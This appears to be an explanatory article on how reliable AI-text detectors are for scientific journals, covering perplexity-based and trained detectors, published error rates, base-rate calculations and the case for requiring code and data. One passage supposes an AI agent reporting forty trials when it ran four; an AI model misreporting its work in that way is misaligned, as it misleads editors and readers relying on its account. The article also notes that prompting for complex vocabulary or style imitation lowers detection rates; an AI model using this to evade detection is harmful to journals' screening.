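# Detecting LLM-generated text in scientific journals: how far detectors can be trusted, and what code, data and provenance records can show instead

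## Three different questions: who wrote the words, who checked them, and was the work done

Scientific journals choose what to publish mainly by reading the manuscripts they receive. Fluent writing used to be weak evidence of effort, because a clear, well-organised manuscript took weeks to produce and few people would spend those weeks on research they had not taken seriously. Large language models (LLMs) have removed that evidence. An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how words tend to follow one another, and can use this to write, edit and summarise prose and computer code. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on one.

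Editors notice the change first in the number of submissions. In *Writing a paper is no longer a signal*, the computer scientist and journal editor Lemire (2026) charts the manuscripts he receives each week. The count is low through the spring, then climbs steeply to a peak of 112. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), editors in applied linguistics and writing studies report that submissions have doubled or even tripled in a year, and some authors now return a complete revision in a single evening. In *Fake papers, flawed research and AI*, Kovac (2026) quotes Adrian Barnett, who studies research integrity at the Australian university QUT. Barnett and a colleague had an AI write a paper in half an hour from a couple of prompts, and he thought it was good enough to get published.

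Journals can respond to LLM-generated text in two broad ways. They can run a detector, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a passage, or they can ask for artefacts and records of where these came from. Artefacts are things other than the paper's prose that others can inspect or run, such as code, data or a formal proof. Which response helps depends on what the editor wants to know. Often the editor wants to know three things: who wrote the words, who checked them, and whether anyone did the work. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

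### How much the prose used to show

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared how complex writing relates to quality in papers with and without signs of LLM help. They collected about 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal, from January 2018 to June 2024. They scored the writing for complexity, with longer sentences and words scoring higher. For preprints posted since 2023, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no statistical trace of LLM help, but a worse chance among papers with that trace. Referees' scores for the 7,243 submissions to the 2024 round of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Publication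 within eighteen months is a crude measure of quality, and the method for detecting LLM help almost certainly misses authors who edit the output heavily. The models of that period also produced much worse prose than today's.

Reviewers' scores alone cannot show whether reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary, because the submissions were changing too. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) therefore compares human reviews with 81,850 reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, all generated in early 2025 by one family of models under one prompt. Because the machine reviews applied the same standard to every year's papers, a change in what they rewarded should reflect a change in the papers. The weight on elaborate general vocabulary barely moved in the machine reviews, from 0.080 to 0.082 (standard deviations of score per standard deviation of the vocabulary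 measure), but fell from 0.142 to −0.015 in the human reviews. Human reviewers seem to have stopped rewarding such vocabulary at about the time LLMs made it easy to produce. The vocabulary measure covers abstracts only, and the comparison assumes that a shift in the mix of papers would push human and machine scores in the same direction, which the design cannot guarantee.

It is less clear that everyone was reading the same signal to begin with. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) apply the same readability formula as Kusumegi's team to submissions to *Organization Science*, the management journal they help to edit, but interpret it the opposite way. They treat a hard-to-read abstract as badly written, and at their journal easier prose went with slightly fewer rejections at the first screen. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes a problem that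 a formula would miss. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), she describes a gloss that makes articles "sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there".

### What peer review does, and what paper mills sell

In peer review, other researchers in a field read a manuscript and advise the editor whether it is sound and worth publishing. The practice began partly as a way to cope with too many manuscripts. In The Atlantic's *Science is Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), the historian Alex Csiszar describes early nineteenth-century letters in which editors complain of unmanageable volumes of submissions. Sending articles to outside experts eased the load.

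At *Organization Science*, a managing editor first checks for plagiarism and other basic problems. A deputy editor then decides whether the paper should go further, and a senior editor closer to the subject either rejects it or picks reviewers. The reviewers write reports and recommend a decision, but the editor makes the decision. A rejection before the reviewers see the paper is called a desk rejection.

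This process does seem to screen out some weak papers. Gartenberg and colleagues found that, since ChatGPT's release, editors desk-rejected 69.6% of manuscripts whose abstracts a detector scored as mostly machine-written, compared with 43.7% of those with little or no machine writing. They invited revisions for 3.2% of the first group and 11.9% of the second. The task force thinks editors were probably judging the papers weak rather than spotting LLM text. But the link between machine writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared manuscripts by the same author. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from using an LLM and how much from differences between authors who use one and those who don't.

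Reviewers normally work from the manuscript without visiting the laboratory, and they miss some errors. *The present and future of peer review* cites a finding that 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly. It also notes that there is no consensus on what peer review is for, which makes its effectiveness hard to judge.

Some manuscripts come from paper mills. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2024), which advises journals on misconduct, describes these as commercial agencies that offer authors fake or manipulated data and articles. Their customers are usually researchers who need publications for a job or a promotion, and who buy whole manuscripts or places on the list of authors. First and last place cost the most, and the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. *Fake publications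 in biomedical science* gives fees from $1,000 to $25,000, depending on the topic, the standing of the target journal and whether the order includes fake experiments.

Paper mills worked at scale before LLMs. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* explains that they probably relied on templates, with ready-made sentences into which a writer inserted a different gene or disease, and puts the number of suspected mill papers over the past twenty years above 400,000. Some mills employed people with doctorates to prepare the text. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes a newer method, which is to run a standard analysis on a public database and have an LLM write the introduction and discussion. Editors reject most mill papers. According to *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*, some get through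 a careless review, and others go to author-suggested reviewers who may be mill members using invented e-mail addresses.

### Four cases

The first question is whether a person or a program wrote the sentences. The second is whether someone competent checked those sentences against the cited papers, numbers and method steps they describe. The third is whether the experiment, survey or computation took place as the paper describes it.

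| Case | Who wrote the words? | Did anyone check them? | Did the work happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real experiment, written up by an LLM | An LLM | Yes, if the authors went through the draft | Yes |
| Invented experiment, written by hand | A person | There is nothing to check them against | **No** |
| Real study with an unchecked machine-written literature review | A person and an LLM | **Not the literature review** | Yes |
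| Study that an AI agent designed, ran and wrote | An LLM | Possibly nobody | Yes, if the agent ran what it reports |

A chemist might spend a year on an experiment, give an LLM her notes and tables, and then check the draft line by line. The LLM wrote the words, but she checked them and did the work, so her paper is at fault only if machine wording is a fault in itself. Most journals do not treat it as one. Kovac reports that they generally let authors use AI for grammar, spelling and readability without disclosing it, and require them to document heavier use. If the chemist hides her use of the LLM, she breaks that rule, but she still did the experiment.

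Undisclosed AI use appears to be fairly common. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) says that three journals sent him largely or substantially AI-generated manuscripts to review within two months. All three journals required disclosure, but in each case it was missing or incomplete. When he raised this, the editors told him they would not act on it. He identified the machine writing by eye, so his account rests on one reader's judgement, but many reviewers are in the same position.

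Someone who makes up a set of readings and writes every sentence himself did write the paper, but he didn't do the work. Of the three questions, whether the work was done is the only one where failure could hurt a patient or mislead another laboratory. Paper mills with human writers used to sell papers like this.

The real study with the unchecked literature review is a more ordinary failure. An epidemiologist collects good data, has an LLM write the background section, and never opens the papers it cites. Susan Scott, editor-in-chief of *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, told Kovac that LLMs often leave out the latest studies, so her journal looks for recent work in the reference list. The background may also cite publications that do not exist. The epidemiologist's results could still be sound, but the account of what was already known is less reliable, and so is any claim that the finding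 is new.

The hardest case to place is the AI agent, an LLM with access to tools, so that it can write and run programs over many steps without a person directing each one. Lemire comes close to this case. When he works on something difficult, he picks the problem and has his agents write a whole paper, with plots, tables and discussion. He says he could easily produce an article every other day. If an agent really ran the trials it reports, the work was done, even though no person did it. But an agent can write that it ran forty trials when it ran four, just as a person can, and if papers appeared every other day, it would be fair to ask whether anyone had read them. A journal may also refuse such a paper because no person will answer for it, even if every number is right. *Nature*, for instance, insists that accountability stays with humans.

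A detector that never made a mistake about who wrote a sentence would flag the chemist's text and the agent's, and pass the forger's.

### Reproducible, robust, replicable

"The work is sound" can mean several things, and three terms distinguish them. Suppose a team reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by five points in 200 patients.

- The result is **reproducible** if someone else runs the team's analysis on the team's data and gets five points again.
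- It is **robust** if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data, for example with a different adjustment for age or a different rule for excluding patients.
- It is **replicable** if another team recruits new patients, asks the same question and finds a consistent effect.

These definitions follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) and, for robustness, The Turing Way, an open handbook on research practice. A result can pass one test and fail the next. A script may return five points on every run, yet the effect may vanish under a slightly different adjustment. A result that holds up under every analysis of those 200 patients may still be due to chance in which patients were studied.

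The terms "reproducible" and "replicable" are not used consistently. The Turing Way records that in 2013 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, introduced definitions that swapped the two, so some older computer-science papers have them the other way round. The National Academies point out that people use them interchangeably in everyday speech. Editors and commentators who ask for "replicable code" nearly always want reproducible code, meaning a program that a stranger can run on the same data to get the numbers in the paper. Replication in the strict sense requires new data, which code alone cannot supply.

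### The argument for artefacts

The case for asking authors for code, data and records, and worrying less about who wrote the prose, rests on four premises.

**Premise 1:** What matters is whether the work was done and is sound.

**Premise 2:** Prose cannot show this.

**Premise 3:** Artefacts are hard to produce without doing the work.

**Premise 4:** Checking artefacts is affordable.

If all four premises hold, journals should ask for artefacts and check them. This section explains what each premise claims, and later sections give the evidence.

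Premise 1 is a value judgment. Under it, the forger's paper ranks below the chemist's whatever a detector reports, and reputation carries no weight. *A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific research findings* similarly bases none of its criteria on a researcher's fame or an institution's prestige, and it criticizes the research culture for relying on proxies such as "published in a peer-reviewed journal". The premise fits experiments and computations best, because in philosophy or literary history most of the work is the argument on the page.

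Premise 2 requires only that the same paragraph could accompany a real experiment or an invented one, so it can be true even if LLM prose is good.

Premise 3 is that providing data and code takes a forger more work than an honest team, because the honest team already has them from the research and the forger has to fabricate them. The argument holds only if the extra work is enough to deter forgers or the forgeries are clumsy enough for someone to notice.

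Premise 4 is also about effort, this time the reader's. The *Science* editorial *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) warned that rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers is already creating bottlenecks. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) uses a theoretical model, with no data, to study what happens if writing comes to take almost no effort but checking still does. Each author has a reputation *ρ*, the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. Using a correct result brings a gain *V*, using a wrong one does damage *D*, and checking takes effort *c*. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or check it. Checking is better than ignoring when *ρV* is greater than *c*, and better than trusting when (1 − *ρ*)*D* is greater than *c*. So readers check only authors with intermediate reputations. With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, readers check authors with reputations between 0.30 and 0.85 if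 *c* is 0.3. The range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.70 if *c* is 0.6, and disappears if *c* is two thirds.

When papers take less effort to write, *c* rises, because more papers compete for the same hours of attention. At a journal, editors would then desk-reject unknown authors and readily accept famous ones, and hardly anyone's work would be properly checked. The outcome in the model depends on how fast the effort of writing and the effort of checking each fall. If AI reduces the effort of checking faster, the range widens again and unknown authors' papers get read.

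## How text detectors work and how often they are wrong

Detectors appeal to editors who lack the time to check submissions properly, because a program can screen every submission within minutes. They assess only who wrote the words. There are two main types. Some measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and others are trained on labelled examples to tell human from machine writing. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) also lists a third type, which looks for an output watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's provider builds into the text the model writes. A journal can use this type only where the provider has added a watermark and offers a way to read it.

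### Scoring how predictable a text is

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually a likely one. People choose words for other reasons and use unlikely ones more often. LLM prose is therefore more predictable than human prose, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes it as relying on statistically likely phrasing.

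The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

where *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token *i* after all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole text. Multiplying the probabilities together, taking the *N*th root and inverting it gives the same number. Suppose a sentence begins "We kept the samples", and the model gives "in" a probability of 1/2, then "the" 1/4, then "freezer" 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity of those three words is 4. They were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. If the sentence ends in "cathedral" instead, with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 20.

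The simplest detector runs a language model over the manuscript and flags the text if its perplexity is low, meaning that the model could easily predict the words. Researchers call such methods zero-shot because they need no training on examples of human and machine writing. This one makes mistakes when people write predictably. Methods sections are full of stock phrases, and people writing in a second language often stick to common words. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. After an LLM had improved the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though a machine had now helped write them. Those detectors are now outdated, but the test shows that text with low perplexity can still be human writing.

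Perplexity can also make LLM text look human-written. If someone asks an LLM for an essay about a lighthouse keeper who breeds axolotls, the essay will contain many words that are hard to predict without the request, which the detector does not have.

Later zero-shot methods are designed to correct for this by comparing how predictable a text is with how predictable alternative wordings would be. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of a passage by replacing a few phrases in each. It compares the probability of the original with the average probability of the copies. LLMs pick likely words, so most changes to their text make it less probable. Changes to a person's text lower the probability by less, and sometimes raise it. A large average drop therefore suggests that an LLM wrote the passage.

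Making and scoring a hundred copies of every passage is slow. Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao and colleagues (2024), skips the copies, because a language model already computes the probability of every alternative token at every position. The method works out the log probability that the passage would have had, on average, if the model had drawn each token at random from those predictions. With *μ* for that average and *σ* for its standard deviation, the score is

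(log *p*(text) − *μ*) / *σ*

and a high score points to a machine.

Binoculars, from Hans and colleagues (2024), uses two similar language models. It computes the text's perplexity with one model, then a cross-perplexity, which measures how hard one model's predictions are for the other to predict at each position in the text. The score is the logarithm of the perplexity divided by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. A story about axolotls in a lighthouse raises both numbers because any continuation is hard to predict, and the division largely cancels the effect. The detector flags text with a low ratio, which means its words are about as predictable as words generated by a model would have been.

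A recent detector, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), compares the perplexity of a text before and after shuffling it. Across 18 languages, it flagged almost no human text as machine-written and missed an average of 8.7% of machine text, though it missed about half in the worst language.

Zero-shot methods need a language model whose predictions resemble those of the model that wrote the text. Detector builders usually have to substitute an open model, because the companies behind the leading closed models do not release full probabilities. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2025) tested seven research detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on kinds of text and models that were new to the detectors. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of human texts, the share of machine text caught was as low as 0% in some settings.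 The seven included trained detectors, so training alone does not remove the problem.

### Learning from labelled examples

A trained classifier is trained on texts whose origin the developer knows. One example is Pangram, a commercial detector that many recent studies use. Its founders, Emi and Spero, explained in a 2024 technical report that for each human document, they prompt an LLM to write another on the same topic and of similar length. Training then adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network gives high scores to the machine documents and low scores to the human ones.

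The matching matters because a network trained mostly on human-written restaurant reviews and machine-written encyclopaedia entries could do well in training by separating reviews from encyclopaedias, and would then be useless on manuscripts. Even with matched pairs, it may pick up an accidental difference, such as a formatting habit. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), it is unresolved whether modern detectors learn general features of machine language or quirks of their training datasets.

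After the first round of training, Pangram's developers run the network on many more human documents, collect the ones it wrongly flags, generate machine counterparts for those, and train it again, a process called hard-negative mining. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Pangram credits this step with pushing its false positive rate towards zero, and that the classifier does not use perplexity. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, is also a trained classifier. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across the text.

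### From manuscript to verdict

Both kinds of detector give a passage a score, and someone has to turn that score into a decision about the paper. The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on the submissions and have explained how they made decisions from its scores. Position papers argue for a view, and the track required authors to write them substantially themselves.

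Pangram first cuts a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words by default. It estimates the probability that each window contains machine-generated text and flags windows above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A 9,000-word paper might have 30 windows, and if 27 were flagged, its score would be 90%. The chairs set a second threshold, desk-rejecting papers that scored 90% or above. They also desk-rejected some papers with lower scores where there was other evidence.

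A score of 100% therefore means only that every window contains enough machine-like text to cross the threshold, not that an LLM wrote every word. Other products also report percentages, but they measure different things. As *Who Wrote This?* points out, "98% AI-generated" could be the probability that an LLM wrote the essay, the probability that the student used one at some stage, or the fraction of the text that looks like machine writing.

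Window size changes the result considerably. The NeurIPS chairs worried that a few machine-written sentences might get a large window flagged, so they compared the default windows with windows of about 100 and about 50 words on ten position papers they had ChatGPT generate. All ten papers scored 100% with the default windows, seven scored at least 90% with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows. The chairs chose 100 words. On the same set of real submissions, this reduced the share scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

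Changing a detector's probability threshold may have little effect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) varied the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 for abstracts from 2023 to 2025. As the threshold rose, the share of published abstracts that Pangram flagged fell from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the share of LLM rewrites that it missed rose from 10.5% to 13.8%. Few scores can have fallen between the two settings, so a slightly higher threshold probably won't make such a detector much more cautious.

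The rule for combining windows also affects false positives. Suppose each window of a human-written paper had a 1% chance of a false flag, independently of the others. A rule that rejected any paper with at least one flag would then reject 26% of human-written papers with 30 windows. A rule that required 27 flags out of 30 would almost never reject one by chance. Independence is too generous an assumption, though, because one author's style runs through the whole paper, and a style that triggers one false flag may well trigger more. Because rates per window and per paper can differ so much, a false positive rate means little without its unit. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Turnitin, which many universities use, reports rates below 4% per sentence and below 1% per document.

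Some detectors can also return a verdict of "mixed", and testers have to decide how to count it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false positive rates on university application essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose when "mixed" counted too.

### What the tests have found

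Accuracy figures from the first year after ChatGPT's release are for detectors that no longer exist in the same form. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) tested twelve public tools and two commercial ones and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", a conclusion that CUNY Graduate Center still cites in its guidance for teachers. Most of the tools' errors were classifying machine-generated text as human-written.

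The commercial detectors of 2026 do far better on simple cases. Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All the passages dated from before 2022, so an LLM is very unlikely to have written any of them. Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote a total of 297 passages from prompts of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that detectors could not rely on format.

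Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, but 16 of those were fiction and only one was scientific. Pangram missed none of the machine-written passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. The same detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author's style, so the near-perfect figures apply only to plainly prompted text.

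A detector that made no errors in this test could still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate were 0.6%, it would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 495 independent passages. For the 165 scientific passages alone, the corresponding rate is 1.8%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each author supplied five passages, so the passages are not fully independent. The authors were also well-known writers whose work had been public for years, and some of it may have been in the detectors' training data.

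Other tests of the same products mostly agree. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's 2025 summary, the test set had 1,992 passages in six everyday genres, from news to résumés but none of them scientific, with machine versions by four models of that year. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on medium-length and long passages, and the commercial detectors did much better than the open-source one on every measure. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

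Jabarian and Imas also suggest that an organisation choose a detector by first deciding what false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then finding the detector that catches the most machine text within that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without losing its ability to catch machine text. This seems a better method for a journal than comparing overall accuracy, because wrongly accusing an author and missing a machine-written paper are very different harms.

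Less evidence exists on scholarly text, but it supports the same conclusion. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 new machine texts, including research abstracts, and neither detector made an error. Karr and colleagues tested both detectors on 306 abstracts published from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and neither flagged any as machine-written. When a model wrote a new abstract from the body of each article, Pangram missed 2.6% of the new abstracts and GPTZero missed 15.7%.

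Nobody can measure the false positive rate this way for more recent writing. Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the abstracts' authors presumably used an LLM, but there is no record of which ones. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% for chemistry to 26.6% for theology, which could reflect how often theologians use LLMs, how they write, or both. Testers have to use older text to be sure that a human wrote it. If people have since picked up phrases from the LLM prose they read, the false positive rate on today's human writing could be higher than these tests suggest.

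The false positive rate also depends on the kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an openly released Pangram model, with thresholds set to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts. The rate was 4.5% on a control collection of English-only web pages and 28.5% on bilingual pages. The method overstates these rates, because any machine text flagged in the control collection counts as an error. Still, a journal can't assume that a vendor's figure will apply to its own submissions. It could estimate its own rate by running the detector on a few thousand archived manuscripts from 2021 or earlier.

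### Why the Florida study is so much harsher

Seth Layton and colleagues at the University of Florida tested five popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer-security conferences before ChatGPT, and on an LLM-generated clone of each paper. They presented the results in *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative* at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6% and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%, according to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026). The team concluded that the tools are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

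Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detectors. Out of 6,000 human-written papers, a detector with the lowest false-positive rate would wrongly flag about three, and one with the highest about 4,100. Two of the five detectors performed well, so the study does not contradict the good results for Pangram and GPTZero, whether or not they were those two. It mainly shows that some of the other detectors on sale are very inaccurate. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found similar variation when it ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. The editing changed scores enough to matter in practice for only seven of the detectors.

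The two ranges are also easy to misread, because the University of Florida gives the extremes without naming the products or pairing each product's two rates. A detector that hardly ever flags anything will have a very low false positive rate and a very high false negative rate, so the 0.05% false positive rate and the 99.6% false negative rate could in principle belong to the same product.

Some of the worst error rates could be due to badly chosen thresholds. A detector that flags 68.6% of human-written papers might still score most machine-written papers higher than most human-written ones. If so, a stricter threshold would flag fewer human-written papers and still catch most machine-written ones. If the scores for the two groups overlap almost completely, no threshold will help. Error rates measured at a single threshold don't show which is the case.

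Epoch AI also used clean passages of prose, whereas a full security paper has formulas, code, tables and a long list of references. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1, a newer version than any in these tests, treats reference sections as out of scope and warns about errors in extracting text from PDF files. However, the greater length of a full paper should make detection more accurate, because the detector has more text to analyze.

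The difference in the machine-written text between the two tests may matter more. A prompt of a few words leaves nearly all the wording to the model, but a model writing from an existing paper has to follow its content and probably reuses some of its terms and phrases. GPTZero missed fewer than 1% of Epoch AI's plainly prompted passages but about 15% of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model write from real articles. The tests also differed in detector version, language model and text length, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, text written from a real paper is closer to what a journal receives than an essay written from a one-line prompt.

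Finally, the Florida team held detectors to a higher standard, asking whether they could decide cases on which careers depend and whether they would still work once authors made a small effort to evade them. Asking the LLM for more complex vocabulary made the detectors much less reliable. AI detectors are too varied to trust or distrust as a group, so an editor choosing one today needs to know the product's name and version and how it performs on similar manuscripts.

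### How many flagged papers are really machine-written

Even a good false positive rate does not tell an editor how likely it is that a flag is right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of submissions that really are of the kind the journal is looking for. Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *m* for the false negative rate. Out of *n* submissions, *bn* are machine-written, and the detector flags (1 − *m*)*bn* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*n* are acceptable, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*n* of those. The share of flags that are right is therefore

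*b*(1 − *m*) / [ *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f* ]

If a journal receives 10,000 submissions and 10% are machine-written, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% would flag 900 of the 1,000 machine-written papers and miss 100. It would also flag 90 of the 9,000 human-written papers. Of the 990 flagged papers, 900 (91%) would be machine-written.

We can now vary the base rate and add a second detector that misses as many machine-written papers but has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

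| Base rate | Machine-written papers flagged | Human-written papers flagged (rate 1%) | Share of flags that are right | Human-written papers flagged (rate 0.1%) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 9 | 99% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 60 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

With the first detector and a base rate of 1%, as in a field where few people submit machine-written papers, a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. At a base rate of 40%, nearly every flag is right, but the number of wrongly flagged authors falls only from 99 to 60. A journal that looks only at the percentage of correct flags may overlook how many people it wrongly accuses. That number also grows with the number of texts screened. CUNY Graduate Center gives the example of 22.35 million first-year college essays, where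 a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 223,500.

The highest false positive rate in the Florida study was 68.6%. If 1,000 of 10,000 submissions were machine-written, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag 6,174 human papers. Even if it also caught all 1,000 machine-written papers, only 14% of its flags would be right, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking submissions at random.

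The formula also shows how large a test has to be. A detector that makes no errors on 495 human passages could still have a false positive rate of 0.6%. At that rate, if 1% of papers were machine-written and the detector missed 10% of them, about 40% of its flags would be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent human texts, none of them wrongly flagged. The Florida study had about 6,000 human texts, so it is the more informative one in this respect, despite its gloomy conclusion.

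A journal will not usually know its base rate, but it can estimate one from the share of submissions that the detector flags. If that share is *q*, then *q* = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*, and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the first example, *q* is 9.9%, and the formula returns the correct 10%. If the detector flagged only 1% of submissions, the estimate would be zero, because false positives alone could account for every flag. Patrick Traynor, one of the Florida authors, told the University of Florida that "we actually don't have tools to measure" how much academic work is AI-generated. That seems too strong if two of the five detectors performed well, because a detector with known, modest error rates can give a usable estimate for a whole journal even when its individual flags are doubtful.

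For example, 42.7% of the position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 scored 90% or more on Pangram with its default windows. The chairs also ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release, and none reached 50%. With zero out of 159, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%. At that rate, about 18 of the roughly 415 flagged NeurIPS papers would be false positives, so at least 95% of the flags should be right, provided that the 2022 papers resemble what people now write without AI help.

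A "right" flag here means only that the paper contains a lot of machine wording. The track allowed copy-editing by LLM, so some of the acceptable papers had been edited by one, and a test on papers from 2022 doesn't show how often a detector flags those. Karr and colleagues found much higher flag rates on abstracts that an LLM had only polished. For a journal with a similar policy, *f* has to include acceptable papers that an LLM has edited, and both the base rate and the share of correct flags will change with it.

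Detectors that respond to similar features of style will tend to fail on the same people, so requiring two of them to agree prevents fewer false positives than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors and a 1% false positive rate each, both would flag only 1 in 10,000 human papers. In the 2023 TOEFL test, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. Their average false positive rate was 61.3%, so independent errors would have produced unanimous flags on about three essays at most. Today's detectors make far fewer mistakes, but a second one from the same family may still repeat the first one's error and make the editor more confident in a wrong result.

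## Why better detectors may not settle the matter

The best commercial detectors made almost no errors on text from plain prompts, but Epoch AI also gave them a harder test. For each of 99 authors, it showed a model five of the author's passages and asked for a new one in the same style on any topic. The same model then wrote a second passage on that topic from a prompt of a few words. The two sets of 297 passages therefore matched in topic and model but differed in whether the model was asked to imitate an author. The table gives the share of imitations that each detector missed.

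| Detector | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific | All imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 5% | 19% | 29% | 18% |

On the 99 plainly prompted scientific passages, the three detectors made one error in total. With so few passages per genre, Pangram's true miss rate on scientific imitations could be from about 18% to 35%. Pangram missed 12% of one model's scientific imitations and 48% of another's, so its average could change as new models come out. Counting verdicts of "mixed" as detections rather than misses would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

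Suppose that 40% of a journal's submissions were machine-written and all of them resembled these imitations. A detector that missed 25% of the machine-written papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones would be right about 98% of its flags, but about 14% of the papers it passed would be machine-written. A researcher could submit such a paper without trying to hide anything, since she may well give an LLM her earlier papers so that the draft sounds like her.

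Layton and colleagues changed the vocabulary instead, asking LLMs to clone the security papers using more complex words. The University of Florida reports that the detectors became dramatically less reliable but gives no error rates for this second set, so it is unclear how much worse it was for the two detectors that had done well on the original clones.

Rarer words raise perplexity, so they should help text evade a detector that relies on it, but other detectors can react the opposite way. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), paraphrasing by a model made the vocabulary more varied, and a RoBERTa-based detector then identified the texts more easily. Variety and complexity are different measures, and the result comes from a single poor detector that flagged 76% of human academic text. Still, no single feature of vocabulary seems to mark machine writing for every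 detector.

### Why scientific prose may be the hardest genre

By convention, scientists avoid jokes and anecdotes and order their material much as others in their field do. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because their formal, formulaic style resembles LLM output. The detectors in that study are old, but the resemblance could remain even as detectors improve.

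The conventions of scientific writing can't be the whole explanation, because the same detectors caught nearly all the plainly prompted scientific passages. Without samples to imitate, a model apparently writes science in a recognisable way. Five samples may be enough to correct most of this in a genre where authors differ little from one another, while a novelist's habits may be harder to pick up. Epoch AI's test was not designed to check this.

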